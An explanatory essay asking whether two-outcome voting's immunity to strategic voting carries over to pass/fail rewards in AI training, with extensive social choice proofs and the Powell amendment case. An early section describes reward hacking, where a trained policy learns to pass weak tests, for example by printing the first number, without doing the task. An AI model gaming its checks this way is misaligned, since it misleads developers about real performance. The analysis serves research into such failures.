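# Two-option voting and pass/fail rewards: does having only two outcomes prevent gaming?

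## Strategic voting, pass/fail rewards and the question that links them

Strategic voting means casting a ballot that misstates the voter's preferences in the hope of a better result than an honest ballot would bring. For example, a supporter of a small party might vote for a large party to keep out a worse one. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result in social choice theory (the mathematical study of collective decisions), nearly every method of choosing among three or more options sometimes rewards such a ballot. But when a majority decides between two options, no voter can gain by voting for the one they like less.

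Developers of AI systems face a problem that looks similar. They train a system by scoring its attempts, and it can learn to score well without doing what they wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Many scores used today have only two values, pass and fail. Since having only two options can remove the incentive to vote strategically, one might hope that having only two scores removes the incentive for reward hacking.

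### Voting rules and misreported rankings

A voting rule is a fixed method that turns voters' reported rankings into one winning option. An option is anything the vote can choose, such as a candidate for office or a site for a new school, and a ranking lists the options from most to least preferred. A voter misreports when their reported ranking differs from their true one. Under plurality, probably the most familiar rule, the option with the most first places wins.

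Conitzer and Walsh give an example with three voters and three candidates, A, B and C, in their handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet. The first voter puts A on top and the second puts B on top. The third voter's true ranking is C, then B, then A. If that voter is honest, each candidate gets one vote and the tie-break elects A, the third voter's last choice. If the third voter puts B on top instead, B wins by two votes to one. The same tactic can also work in a larger electorate. If A has 45 first places, B has 45 and C has 11, with the same tie-break, any one of C's supporters who prefers B to A can elect B by switching.

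The philosopher Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, defined strategic voting roughly as misrepresenting one's preferences to secure an outcome one prefers. A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever do this. A single combination of ballots at which one voter could gain disqualifies a rule, however rare that combination is, so strategic voting can be uncommon in practice even under a rule that is not strategy-proof. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of seminar slides on the 1973 paper, lists ignorance and integrity among the reasons voters may not vote strategically even when they could gain from it.

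Conitzer and Walsh use "manipulation" as a technical term, without implying blame, but they do identify harms it causes. A candidate most voters like can lose only because everyone expects them to do badly. Well-informed voters also benefit more from their votes than others do.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives an exact statement of the theorem. Take any rule that picks a single option from ranked ballots without using chance. At least one of these is then true:

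- some voter can, at some combination of ballots, gain by misreporting;
- the rule is dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter always gets their first choice from among the possible outcomes;
- the rule has no more than two possible outcomes.

So every non-dictatorial rule with at least three attainable outcomes can be manipulated. The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. Suppose instead that the options are tax rates, and that each voter has a favourite rate and likes the others less the further they are to either side of it. Conitzer and Walsh explain that electing the median voter's favourite is then strategy-proof, even with many rates to choose from.

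Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that no voting procedure could rule out strategic voting. Gibbard published a proof in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently found another by a quite different route. *Mark Allen Satterthwaite* (Eichinger 2009), a seminar presentation on Satterthwaite's 1975 paper, traces the result to a 1973 doctoral thesis. Gibbard proved a broader result about what he called game forms, which are schemes of any kind in which people's chosen actions, whether ballots or not, determine an outcome. If a game form has at least three possible outcomes and nobody is a dictator, then somebody will sometimes lack an action that is best whatever the others do.

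The theorem applies only if at least three options can win, however many the ballot lists. Satterthwaite's version, as Eichinger sets it out, distinguishes the number of options listed from the number that can win. Conitzer and Walsh state the theorem for rules with three or more options, and list as one way out that some option never wins under any ballots. But barring one option would not exempt a rule with ten, because nine could still win. For example, a town's ballot might list ten uses for a vacant plot, while its rule compares only the park and the library and ignores how voters rank the rest. Only two uses can win, so the theorem does not apply. It would apply if a third use could win under even one combination of ballots.

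Escaping the theorem doesn't make a rule strategy-proof either. A rule that gave victory to the option with fewer votes would have only two outcomes, yet it would give everyone a reason to misreport. *The Geometry of Manipulation*, a mathematical paper on how often manipulation is possible, states that two-outcome rules are safe from manipulation provided they are monotone, meaning that extra support for an option never makes it lose. Majority rule is monotone.

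### How training with pass/fail rewards works

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an AI system by trial and reward. The system has a policy, which is its way of behaving, described as the probability it gives to each possible response or action. After an attempt it receives a reward, a number. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected reward, the average over everything the policy might do, weighted by how likely it is to do it:

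$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ produces response $y$, and $R(y)$ is the reward for that response. A reward may be graded, like the share of tests that a program passes, or pass/fail, meaning 1 if the response is accepted and 0 otherwise. With a pass/fail reward, the sum adds up the probabilities of the accepted responses, so the expected reward is the probability of passing. For example, a policy that passes three times in ten has an expected reward of 0.3.

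For language models, which write text and code, this kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training such models, introduced the term. In earlier practice, the reward came from a second model trained to predict which responses people would prefer. RLVR replaces that model with a verifier, which is whatever decides if an attempt passes. A verifier can be a program, a model or a person, but in RLVR it is typically a program.

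In one round of training, the model writes several answers to a question, and the verifier marks each one 0 or 1. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training problems automatically, describes how the training procedure then makes the answers marked 1 more likely and those marked 0 less likely. The size of each change depends on the marks of the whole group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) sets out the common method, which subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one passes, its weight rises to about +2.65. If all eight get the same mark, the model learns nothing from that question because there is no difference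 to compare.

Verifiers work differently in different subjects. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard arrangement in mathematics. The model reasons at whatever length it needs and writes its final answer in a marked box. A program then gives 1 if the boxed answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, without checking the reasoning.

A coding problem can have many correct solutions, so the verifier runs the program instead of comparing its text to a reference answer. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines the reward from a set of tests, each pairing an input with the output the program should produce.

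For formal proofs, the verifier can be Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a proof-writing model using Lean's checks of both whole proofs and individual steps, since one failed step invalidates everything after it.

### When passing and succeeding come apart

In all three settings, the developer has an intended task in mind, and the verifier measures a stand-in for it. Suppose the task is to write a program that reads a list of numbers and prints the largest. The tests are "9 4 1", "7 7 2" and "5", which should give 9, 7 and 5. The largest number happens to come first in every test, so a program that prints the first number on the list passes all three, although it would fail on "2 8". This is an accepted error, an attempt that passes the verifier but fails the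 intended task. Suppose another program finds the largest number but prints it as "9.0", and the verifier compares the output with "9" character by character. This is a rejected success, an attempt that does the intended task but fails the verifier. Statisticians would call these mistakes a false positive and a false negative, respectively.

Verifiers differ in which mistake they tend to make. A failed test usually reveals a real fault, while a passed test shows only that this test found none, so *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* treats failures as a much more reliable signal than passes. Programs that match mathematical answers tend instead to reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, note that a text comparison may treat the equal answers "1/2" and "0.5" as different. They also report that one rule-based checker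 rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a standard set of mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while performance on the intended task falls or is bypassed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, recall a well-known case from a racing game, in which a boat that earned points for collecting power-ups went round in circles collecting them instead of following the track. That reward was a running total. The same thing can happen on paper with a pass/fail reward, as these invented figures for the largest-number task show:

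| What the program does | Intended task | Verifier | Share of attempts before training | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the largest number as "9" | succeeds | passes | 30% | 20% |
| Prints the first number | fails | passes | 10% | 70% |
| Prints the largest number as "9.0" | succeeds | fails | 20% | 0% |
| Anything else | fails | fails | 40% | 10% |

Expected reward rises from 0.4 to 0.9, while the share of programs that actually find the largest number falls from 50% to 20%. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) call the fraction of accepted attempts that are errors the "hacked share", and here it rises from a quarter to nearly four fifths. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. The table shows only that this is arithmetically possible with a pass/fail reward. Whether real training moves in this direction is an empirical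 question.

### Does the protection carry over?

Some researchers already claim that pass/fail rewards give some protection against gaming. *CurES* (2025), a paper on choosing which questions to train on, describes a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else, and states that this simple design partly mitigates reward hacking. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a fixed checking program leaves no learned reward model to fool, so the only remaining failure is finding solutions that pass without being correct. Those are accepted errors, so this is a large exception. Gupta and Joshi observe that people have widely assumed RLVR is hard to game. They cite an earlier survey that presents it as nearly eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

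These arguments conflate having only two possible rewards with having a program assign them. A program can return a graded reward, such as the share of tests passed, while a person can return only pass or fail. If the protection against gaming comes from using a program, the number of possible rewards is irrelevant.

The voting theorem's conclusion no longer follows when there are only two outcomes, and majority rule between two options gives no voter a reason to misreport. This suggests that having only two outcomes might itself prevent gaming. A pass/fail reward also has exactly two values. Does training a policy on one provide any of the same protection, or can the policy still game the check that decides what passes?

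The fact that both settings involve the number two is weak evidence that they are alike, so the comparison needs testing part by part. An election has voters, each with a true ranking and a reported one, and an outcome that applies to all of them. When a model writes eight answers and a program marks them, it is not obvious what corresponds to each of these parts, or whether "two" counts the same kind of thing as it does in an election.

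The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies directly to one branch of AI training. Developers sometimes train a model on the judgements of several people, each of whom might misstate their preferences to pull the model their way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves a limit on what strategy-proof training methods can achieve in this setting. It shows that a method that beat the limit would yield a non-dictatorial, strategy-proof voting rule with at least three attainable options, which the theorem rules out. The voters in this case are people with their own preferences, but when the verifier is a fixed program, nobody votes, so a guarantee about honest voting does not automatically apply to training.

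## Why no voter gains by misreporting between two options

In the town example, the voting rule compares only two uses for a vacant plot, the park and the library. If every voter prefers one to the other and each ballot names one of the two, the rule only has to settle, for every possible group of park supporters, whether the park wins. Such a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is monotone.

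### The proof

Ana prefers the park to the library, and the voting rule is monotone, meaning that extra support never makes a winning option lose. If the park wins when Ana votes honestly, she has nothing to gain by misreporting. If the library wins, her only other ballot is a vote for the library, which adds to its support, so it still wins. The same reasoning applies to anyone who prefers the library, with the options swapped.

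If a rule isn't monotone, the park wins with some group of supporters but loses with a larger group that includes all of them. Suppose the extra supporters switch from the library to the park one at a time. At some step, one voter, Ben, switches to the park and the result flips from park to library. With everyone else's vote unchanged, the library wins if Ben votes for the park, and the park wins if he votes for the library. Whichever option he prefers, he gets it only by voting for the other, so the rule isn't strategy-proof.

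For example, suppose there are three voters and the park wins if an odd number of them support it. If two of them support it, the park loses, and either supporter could make it win by voting against it.

The town's actual ballot asks people to rank ten uses. With strict preferences, a strategy-proof rule that can elect only the park or the library has to disregard the other eight. If it didn't, there would be two sets of ballots that produce different winners even though every voter ranks the park and the library the same way in both. If we switch from one set to the other one voter at a time, at some point a single voter's switch changes the winner. That voter prefers the same option on both ballots, but only one of the ballots gets it elected. If the other ballot is the honest one, the voter gains by lying. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010) prove this and the monotonicity result together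 in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains*, in a form that also allows for indifferent voters.

### Where a third option breaks the proof

In the three-voter plurality election between A, B and C, the voter whose true ranking was C, then B, then A could stop A from winning by putting B first. The two-option argument fails here at the step about Ana's "only other ballot", because a voter ranking three options has five false rankings available, including one that helps. Monotonicity still holds, since plurality never makes an option lose because it gained a first place.

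That ballot falsely ranks B above C and truthfully ranks B above A, and it changes the result from A to B. The voter lies about one pair of options to get a better result on a different pair. With two options there is only one pair, so any lie must be about the comparison that the vote decides, and it can only help the option the voter likes less.

Berga and Moreno (2020), in *Preference Reversal and Group Strategy-Proofness*, study a condition that captures this. Whenever a change of ballots moves the result from one option to another, at least one voter must have switched from ranking the old winner higher to ranking the new winner higher. Plurality violates this condition in the example, because the third voter ranked B above A on both ballots and nobody else changed their ballot. Berga and Moreno prove that any rule meeting the condition is strategy-proof, however many options it has.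 When only two options can win and preferences are strict, every strategy-proof rule also meets the condition.

### The family of two-option rules

Majority rule is only one of the rules that the proof covers. *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference* (Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao, 2020) describes every strategy-proof rule with two possible outcomes when preferences are strict. Each rule has a collection of "winning" groups of voters, and the park wins exactly when its supporters form a winning group. Any collection gives a strategy-proof rule as long as adding members to a winning group never makes it a losing one.

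A supermajority rule counts a group as winning if it contains at least, say, two thirds of the voters. A weighted majority gives some voters more votes than others, as in a shareholder vote. Under unanimity with a default, the park wins only if everyone supports it; otherwise the town gets the library. A dictatorship counts a group as winning whenever it includes one particular person. Constant rules, which always choose the park or always choose the library, are also strategy-proof, because no ballot changes the outcome.

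Three voters can form eight groups, counting the empty one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 conceivable rules. Only 20 are monotone:

| The park wins | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| never | 1 |
| always | 1 |
| if one particular voter supports it (dictatorship) | 3 |
| if two particular voters both support it | 3 |
| if at least one of two particular voters supports it | 3 |
| if at least one of the three supports it | 1 |
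| if at least two support it (majority) | 1 |
| if all three support it (unanimity, with the library as default) | 1 |
| if one particular voter and at least one other support it | 3 |
| if one particular voter supports it, or both of the others do | 3 |

These totals are the Dedekind numbers, which count the monotone functions from a given number of yes/no inputs to a single yes/no output. Here, each input is one voter's vote. MathWorld's *Dedekind Number* also gives 20 for three inputs and credits the count to Dedekind (1897). Cook's *Enumerating monotone Boolean functions* lists the 20 functions as code and gives 168 for four inputs, 7,581 for five and 7,828,354 for six.

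With three voters, every rule in the table is a weighted majority with suitable weights and quota. In the last row, for instance, one voter has two votes, the others have one each, and the park needs two. With four voters, some rules are not weighted majorities. Suppose the park wins exactly when Ana and Ben both support it or Carla and Dan both do. If weights could produce this rule, each of those pairs would have to reach the quota, so all four voters together would hold at least twice the quota. But Ana and Carla together fall short of the quota, and so do Ben and Dan, so all four would also have to hold less than twice the quota, which is a contradiction. The rule is still monotone, so nobody can gain by misreporting under it.

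If a third option can win, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem eliminates almost all of these voting rules. With three voters, only the three dictatorships remain. With six voters, the count falls from 7,828,354 to six.

Basile and colleagues' description of the three-option case shows what causes the collapse. An option wins if the voters who rank it first form a winning group, but the winning groups must now meet two more conditions. The voters shared by any two winning groups must also form a winning group, and if the electorate is split in two, exactly one of the parts must be winning. Majority rule fails the first condition. With three voters, Ana and Ben are a majority, and so are Ben and Carla, but Ben, the only voter in both groups, is not a majority alone.

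Suppose the smallest winning group has more than one member, and Ana is one of them. Either Ana alone is a winning group or everyone except Ana is. If Ana alone is, the original group wasn't the smallest. If everyone except Ana is, their overlap with the original group is also a winning group, and it has one fewer member, so again the original group wasn't the smallest. The smallest winning group must therefore be a single person, a dictator who always gets their first choice.

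### How May's theorem picks out majority rule

Strategy-proofness doesn't favour majority rule over the other members of the family. Kenneth May's theorem of 1952 does, by adding requirements of fairness. May allowed voters to be indifferent and allowed the result to be a tie. Majority rule, which declares a tie when the two sides are equal, is then the only rule with these properties:

- anonymity: swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result;
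- neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too, and a tie stays a tie;
- positive responsiveness: if an option is tied or winning and one voter then moves in its favour, it wins outright.

Anonymity alone cuts the 20 three-voter rules to five, because the rule can then depend only on how many people support the park. The park wins if it has at least *k* supporters, where *k* is a whole number from 0 (the park always wins) to 4 (it never wins). For *n* voters there are *n* + 2 such quota rules. Neutrality alone cuts the 20 to the three dictatorships and majority rule, so majority rule is the only one that satisfies both conditions.

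With an even number of voters, anonymity and neutrality conflict unless ties are possible. Suppose two people support the park and two the library. If everyone switches sides, neutrality requires a different winner, but each option still has two votes, so anonymity requires the same winner. Both conditions can hold only if the result is a tie.

This argument works for any equal split, with any number of people indifferent, so it is also the first step of May's proof. When the park has more supporters than the library, say five to three, we can start from a three-to-three tie in which the two extra supporters are indifferent. When one of them switches to supporting the park, positive responsiveness makes the park win, and it still wins when the other switches too. By neutrality, the same holds for the library, so the larger side always wins.

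Without positive responsiveness, other rules would also meet May's conditions. For example, a rule could declare a tie unless all the voters agreed. It would treat voters and options equally, but it would hardly ever decide anything. A town that must build something has to break ties, and each way of doing so gives up one of May's conditions. Always choosing the library in a tie violates neutrality, giving the mayor a casting vote violates anonymity, and tossing a coin satisfies both but leaves the result to chance.

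### When voters may be indifferent

Indifferent voters give the family many more members, but they don't undo the basic result. Suppose that a rule is anonymous, so that it depends only on *k*, the number of voters who prefer the park, and *m*, the number who prefer the library. Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020), in *Geometry of anonymous binary social choices that are strategy-proof*, prove that the rule is strategy-proof exactly when

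$$f(k,m)=\text{park} \;\Rightarrow\; f(k+1,m)=f(k,m-1)=\text{park}.$$

If the park is winning, it still wins after an indifferent voter starts to prefer it or a library supporter becomes indifferent. The proof is the same as before. If the park lost because an indifferent voter started to prefer it, that voter would gain by pretending to still be indifferent.

However, there are many more anonymous strategy-proof rules when voters may declare indifference. Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020), in *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice*, count 2ⁿ⁺¹ such rules for *n* voters, compared with *n* + 2 when voters may not declare indifference. For three voters that is 16 instead of five, and for eleven voters it is 4,096 instead of 13.

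The extra rules apply several quotas in turn. In one example, eleven people decide whether to replace the status quo. The change goes through if at least five want it, and the status quo stays if at least seven want to keep it. Both conditions can fail if enough voters are indifferent, for instance when three want the change, six oppose it and two don't mind. A lower quota of two supporters then applies, so the change goes through. With only one supporter and six opponents, the status quo would stay.

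When voters can be indifferent, a strategy-proof rule can also reject an option that nobody opposes. *On Strategy-proof Social Choice between Two Alternatives* (Lahiri and Pramanik, 2017) gives the example of a rule that keeps the status quo unless every voter prefers the change. If 99 people want the park and one person doesn't mind either way, the town keeps what it has. Economists call this result inefficient because the park would please 99 people and harm nobody.

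Larsson and Svensson (2006), in *Strategy-proof voting on the full preference domain*, extended the classical results to voters who may be indifferent. For two options, the rules that are both strategy-proof and efficient are called voting by extended committees. Such a rule has a separate list of winning groups for each possible set of voters who aren't indifferent, plus a fixed winner if everyone is indifferent. Across these lists, a group that wins despite Ben's opposition must still win when Ben becomes indifferent, and a group that loses even with his support must still lose without it.

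Lahiri and Pramanik drop the efficiency requirement and find a wider class of strategy-proof rules, in which a large enough set of indifferent voters can trigger a default outcome by itself. They argue this can be desirable. People who abstain, or who choose "none of the above" on an Indian ballot, could be counted as indifferent, and under an efficient rule, a single voter with a preference decides the outcome even if the other 99 are indifferent. A town with 100 voters could instead build the park only if nobody prefers the library and fewer than 60 voters are indifferent, so at least 41 must want the park. That rule is also strategy-proof.

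Finally, options that can't win may affect the result. Basile, Bhaskara Rao and Rao (2024), in *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives*, construct a rule that amounts to the following. Ana gets whichever of the park and the library she prefers. When she is indifferent between them, the town builds the library if she prefers a car park to both, and the park otherwise. The town never builds the car park, but her opinion of it can decide which of the other two gets built. She still has no reason to lie about it, because it counts only when she doesn't care which one wins.

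### Groups of voters who coordinate

Suppose that several park supporters agree to misreport together. If the library would have won with honest votes, their misreporting only moves support from the park to the library, or to neither where the ballot allows it. Under a monotone rule, the library still wins. The argument for one voter therefore also applies to a group, as long as every member is supposed to gain. According to Berga and Moreno, their earlier work with Barberà showed that protecting against misreporting by individuals is equivalent to protecting against it by groups whenever at most three options can win.

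This result requires a finite number of voters, as Basile and colleagues point out in their work on two-valued rules. In an artificial example, the electorate is infinite and the park wins only if finitely many people support it. One ballot can't turn an infinite number of supporters into a finite one, so no individual can affect the result. But if everyone prefers the park and votes for it, the library wins, and everyone would gain if they all voted for the library instead. The proof for ordinary electorates moves from one group of supporters to another by changing ballots one at a time, which here would take infinitely many steps.

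The other condition, that every member gains, matters in real elections. Suppose that Ana prefers the park, Ben prefers the library, Carla is indifferent, and ties go to the library. Carla can report a preference for the park as a favour to Ana, and the park wins. Ana gains, and Carla loses nothing. Barberà and colleagues show that very few rules can withstand groups in which some members gain and the others merely don't lose. With three or more voters, only veto rules can. Under a veto rule one option, say the library, wins as soon as anybody prefers it, and the park wins only if somebody prefers it and nobody objects. (If everyone is indifferent, either may win.)

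Their proof relies on indifferent voters like Carla. If there are voters on both sides and an indifferent voter's report could change the result, that voter and the losing side can together bring about the outcome the losing side wants. A rule that resists such groups therefore can't let indifferent voters influence a contested vote. Majority rule lets them do so, so it fails this stronger test, although it passes the one in which every member of the group must gain.

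### What the result assumes

The proof assumes that the two options are fixed before anyone votes. If people's ballots or other actions also determine which two options reach the vote, people may gain by acting strategically to influence that choice.

It also assumes an honest count. A monotonic rule gives voters no reason to lie about their preferences, but it doesn't stop a clerk from losing or adding ballots.

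The argument assumes that nobody pays for votes. Suppose that 51 voters prefer the park and would each give up to €10 to have it, while 49 prefer the library and would each give up to €1,000. The park wins by 51 to 49. If one library supporter pays two park supporters €20 each to change sides, the library wins instead. Each of the two loses something worth €10 and receives €20, so both gain by misreporting, and the buyer is €960 better off. Majority rule is still monotone, but these voters are no longer choosing between two outcomes, because "the library and €20" differs from "the library". A promise to return the favour in a later vote could have the same effect.

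For a similar reason, voters must care only about which option wins. Someone who wants the park to win narrowly, so that the council doesn't get overconfident, may vote for the library when a landslide for the park looks certain. For that person, each margin of victory is a different outcome, so there are far more than two outcomes. The proof also assumes that voters know which option they prefer, so it doesn't cover voters who share a goal and differ only in their information about how to reach it.

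Even when all of these assumptions hold, the winner need not be a good choice. In the example with the 51 and the 49, honest voting chooses the park, which is worth €510 in total to its supporters, over the library, which is worth €49,000 in total to its supporters. Majority rule ignores how strongly voters prefer one option to the other, and so must every strategy-proof rule for two options that doesn't use payments. Suppose the ballot asked for the strength of each voter's preference, and in some situation a strong preference for the park would make it win where a mild one would not. Every voter with a mild preference for the park would then have a reason to exaggerate. Lahiri and Pramanik point to work by Marchant and Mishra on two-option rules that use payments.

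## How strategy returns when two options must be chosen from many

The guarantee for two-option votes assumes that the two options are fixed before anyone votes. But a town could use a vacant plot in many ways, and a parliament could pass many versions of a bill, so the options have to be narrowed to two. Legislatures and committees often do this by holding a series of votes, each between two options. Voters can gain by misreporting their preferences in such a series, even if every vote uses majority rule.

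### A worked example

Suppose the town is considering a park, a library and a swimming pool, and its 300 voters form three groups of 100:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | park | library | pool |
| 2 | library | pool | park |
| 3 | pool | park | library |

The town votes first on the park against the library, and then on the winner against the pool. If everyone votes honestly, the park wins the first round by 200 votes to 100, with the support of groups 1 and 3. In the second round, groups 2 and 3 prefer the pool to the park, so the pool, which is group 1's last choice, wins by 200 to 100.

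Now suppose that group 1 votes for the library in the first round, although it prefers the park. The library wins that round by 200 to 100. It then beats the pool by the same margin, because groups 1 and 2 both prefer it. Group 1 gets its second choice instead of its third. Only 51 of its 100 members needed to switch, and if each group were a single voter, one person could have changed the result alone.

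The majority preferences here form a cycle. Most voters prefer the park to the library, most prefer the library to the pool, and most prefer the pool to the park, so whatever the town builds, a majority would have preferred one of the other options.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies when a group splits the decision into two-option votes, because any of the three options can win and no voter is a dictator.

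### What a first-round vote decides

*Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 1998) uses the same cycle with three voters and solves it by working backwards. In the last round only two options remain and the result is final, so everyone does best to vote honestly. Voters who know each other's preferences can therefore predict that the pool will win if the park goes through, and that the library will win if the library goes through. This means the first-round vote between the park and the library is in effect a choice between the pool and the library. Groups 1 and 2 prefer the library, so they vote for it. Group 3 prefers the pool, so it votes for the park.

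Farquharson defined this way of voting in 1969 and called it sophisticated voting. In longer sequences, voters reason the same way, working out what would happen in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

In one sense the two-option guarantee still holds, since at each stage every voter supports whichever of two final results they prefer. But those results are no longer listed on the ballot, so voters have to work them out from what they know about other voters. In a single majority vote between two options, they don't need to know anything about anyone else. Suppose group 1 is wrong about group 2, which in fact ranks the park above the pool. The park would have won both rounds if group 1 had voted honestly, but group 1 voted for the library and so lost its first choice.

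### Power over the agenda

The order of the votes also matters. With the same three groups, each option can win under some order:

| First vote | Added in the second vote | Winner if everyone votes honestly | Winner if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| park or library | pool | pool | library |
| library or pool | park | park | pool |
| pool or park | library | library | park |

A chair who sets the order can therefore get any of the three results, provided the chair knows whether the voters will vote honestly or look ahead. The chair should bring in the preferred option last if they vote honestly, or the option that the preferred one would beat if they look ahead.

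*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) considers policies that vary in several respects at once, such as a budget split between schools, roads and hospitals. It shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, majority preferences over such policies generally form cycles that include practically every possible policy. Someone can then construct a series of majority votes that leads from almost any policy to almost any other.

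The destination can even be something that every voter likes less than the starting point. Some preferences that Dutta and colleagues use for a related purpose show how this happens. Suppose three councillors rank four options as follows:

- the first: library, park, car park, pool;
- the second: park, car park, pool, library;
- the third: pool, library, park, car park.

If all three vote honestly, the library beats the park, then the pool beats the library, and finally the car park beats the pool, each by two votes to one. The council ends up with a car park, although all three prefer the park.

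Councillors who looked ahead would avoid this and end up with the library, even with the same order of votes. Dutta and colleagues point out that when voters are strategic and the list of options is fixed, no order of successive votes can produce an option that everyone ranks below another on the list. So strategic voting sometimes protects voters from whoever controls the agenda.

Agenda power has other limits too. In the earlier tax-rate example, the agenda setter has no cycle to exploit. The median voter's favourite rate beats every other, so if people vote honestly, it wins whenever it comes up for a vote, in any order. For options that differ on several dimensions, Feld, Grofman and Miller found in *Limits on Agenda Control* that a sequence of votes is much easier to move towards the centre of opinion than away from it. They expect plausible agendas to end near the centre, even though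 McKelvey's theorem allows almost any result.

### The Powell amendment

The best-known historical example is disputed. In 1956 the US House of Representatives considered a bill to help pay for building schools. Congressman Adam Clayton Powell wanted to deny the money to segregated schools, which the Supreme Court had ruled unconstitutional two years earlier. According to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*, the House adopted an amendment to do this on 5 July by 225 votes to 192. It then rejected the amended bill.

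The political scientist William Riker argued that the amendment killed a bill that would otherwise have passed. Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013), a short popular account, describes the three groups in Riker's analysis. Their rankings were:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | amended bill | original bill | no bill |
| Southern Democrats | original bill | no bill | amended bill |
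| Republicans | no bill | amended bill | original bill |

This is the same cycle as in the town example. The House chose first between the amended and original bills, then between the winner and no bill. Northern Democrats were in the position of group 1. They voted honestly for the amendment and got no bill, but they could have had the original bill if they had voted against the amendment.

They had reason to expect this. In March 1956, the Harvard Crimson article *The Powell Amendment* warned that the amendment would probably end any chance of school aid in that session, although it expected Southern senators to do the blocking. Riker later argued that northern members' constituents left them no choice. A member who voted against desegregation to save the school bill would have had to explain that vote at home. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins,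 2006) argues that successful "killer amendments" generally depend on such a constraint, because the bill's supporters could otherwise always defeat them by voting strategically.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Krehbiel and Rivers in 1990 and Gilmour in 2001 doubted that most southern Democrats had ever supported the original bill. If most of them opposed it, the House would have rejected it even without Powell's amendment, so there would have been no cycle and the amendment would not have been what killed the bill. The recorded votes can't settle this, because once the amendment passed, the House never voted on the original bill.

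Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, makes a different argument against Riker's explanation. When the same issues came up again in 1957, the members who had failed to vote strategically in 1956 voted against the desegregation amendment. Mackie concludes that their constituents can't have been what stopped them in 1956. That seems a little hasty, since the members had by then watched one school bill fail and may have found the vote easier to explain. But the 1957 vote does count against the idea that voters at home made strategic voting impossible.

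The most direct evidence on the missing vote favours Riker. Party whips, who count votes for the leadership, had asked Democrats how they would vote on the school bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins describe work by Evans and colleagues, who found that enough southern Democrats had answered "yes" or "leaning yes" for the original bill to pass easily. Evans (2012), in *Archival Sources Congressional Whip Count Database*, judges the Democratic records for 1955–61 nearly complete. Members might have voted differently on the day, but their answers make it more likely than not that the bill had a majority before the amendment.

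If Riker was right, the case is also unusual. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched the House's recorded votes from 1953 to 2004 and found 134 measures that failed on final passage. Only 26 of these had earlier been amended by a recorded vote. After examining voting patterns and each bill's history, they identified five cases that looked like genuine killer amendments. The search would have missed any bill that never reached a vote because its supporters feared such an amendment.

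### When candidates decide whether to stand

Candidates can change an election's result by withdrawing. In the earlier plurality election, A beat B on a tie-break, and C's 11 supporters could have elected B by switching. If they all prefer B to A and C withdraws, B wins by 56 to 45. The withdrawal elects B, as a few strategic votes would have, but every ballot is honest.

Voting in rounds has the same weakness. Suppose A, B and C are standing for mayor, and three equal groups of voters rank them A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. The town votes on A against B and then on the winner against C. Voters who look ahead elect B, just as they chose the library. If C withdraws, however, A beats B, so C gains by withdrawing if C prefers A to B. If the voters are honest instead, C wins. A then gains by withdrawing if A prefers B to C, because B beats C when A is not in the race.

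Economists call this strategic candidacy. Dutta and colleagues showed in a 2001 paper that it affects practically every way of holding an election. They call a procedure candidate stable if, when every potential candidate stands, no loser could change the winner by withdrawing. They also require that a candidate whom all voters rank first wins, and that the result depends only on how voters rank the people standing. With three or more potential candidates, every procedure that meets these conditions is dictatorial. With only two, majority rule is candidate stable because the winner still wins if the loser withdraws.

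A candidate who can change the result by withdrawing doesn't necessarily want to. But when candidates don't vote, the procedure doesn't use their preferences. If C's withdrawal would change the winner from B to A, it would do so even if C preferred A to B, and C would then gain by withdrawing. A non-dictatorial procedure therefore can't rule out strategic withdrawals. This argument can fail when candidates also vote, and Dutta and colleagues construct a non-dictatorial procedure for that case in which no candidate ever gains by withdrawing.

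Strategic candidacy can also remove the protection that voters got from looking ahead. Strategic voting in successive rounds never elects someone whom all the voters rank below another candidate if the list is fixed, but it can if candidates choose whether to stand. In Dutta and colleagues' example, which is the source of the three councillors' preferences, the candidate in the car park's position can win although all three voters prefer the one in the park's position.

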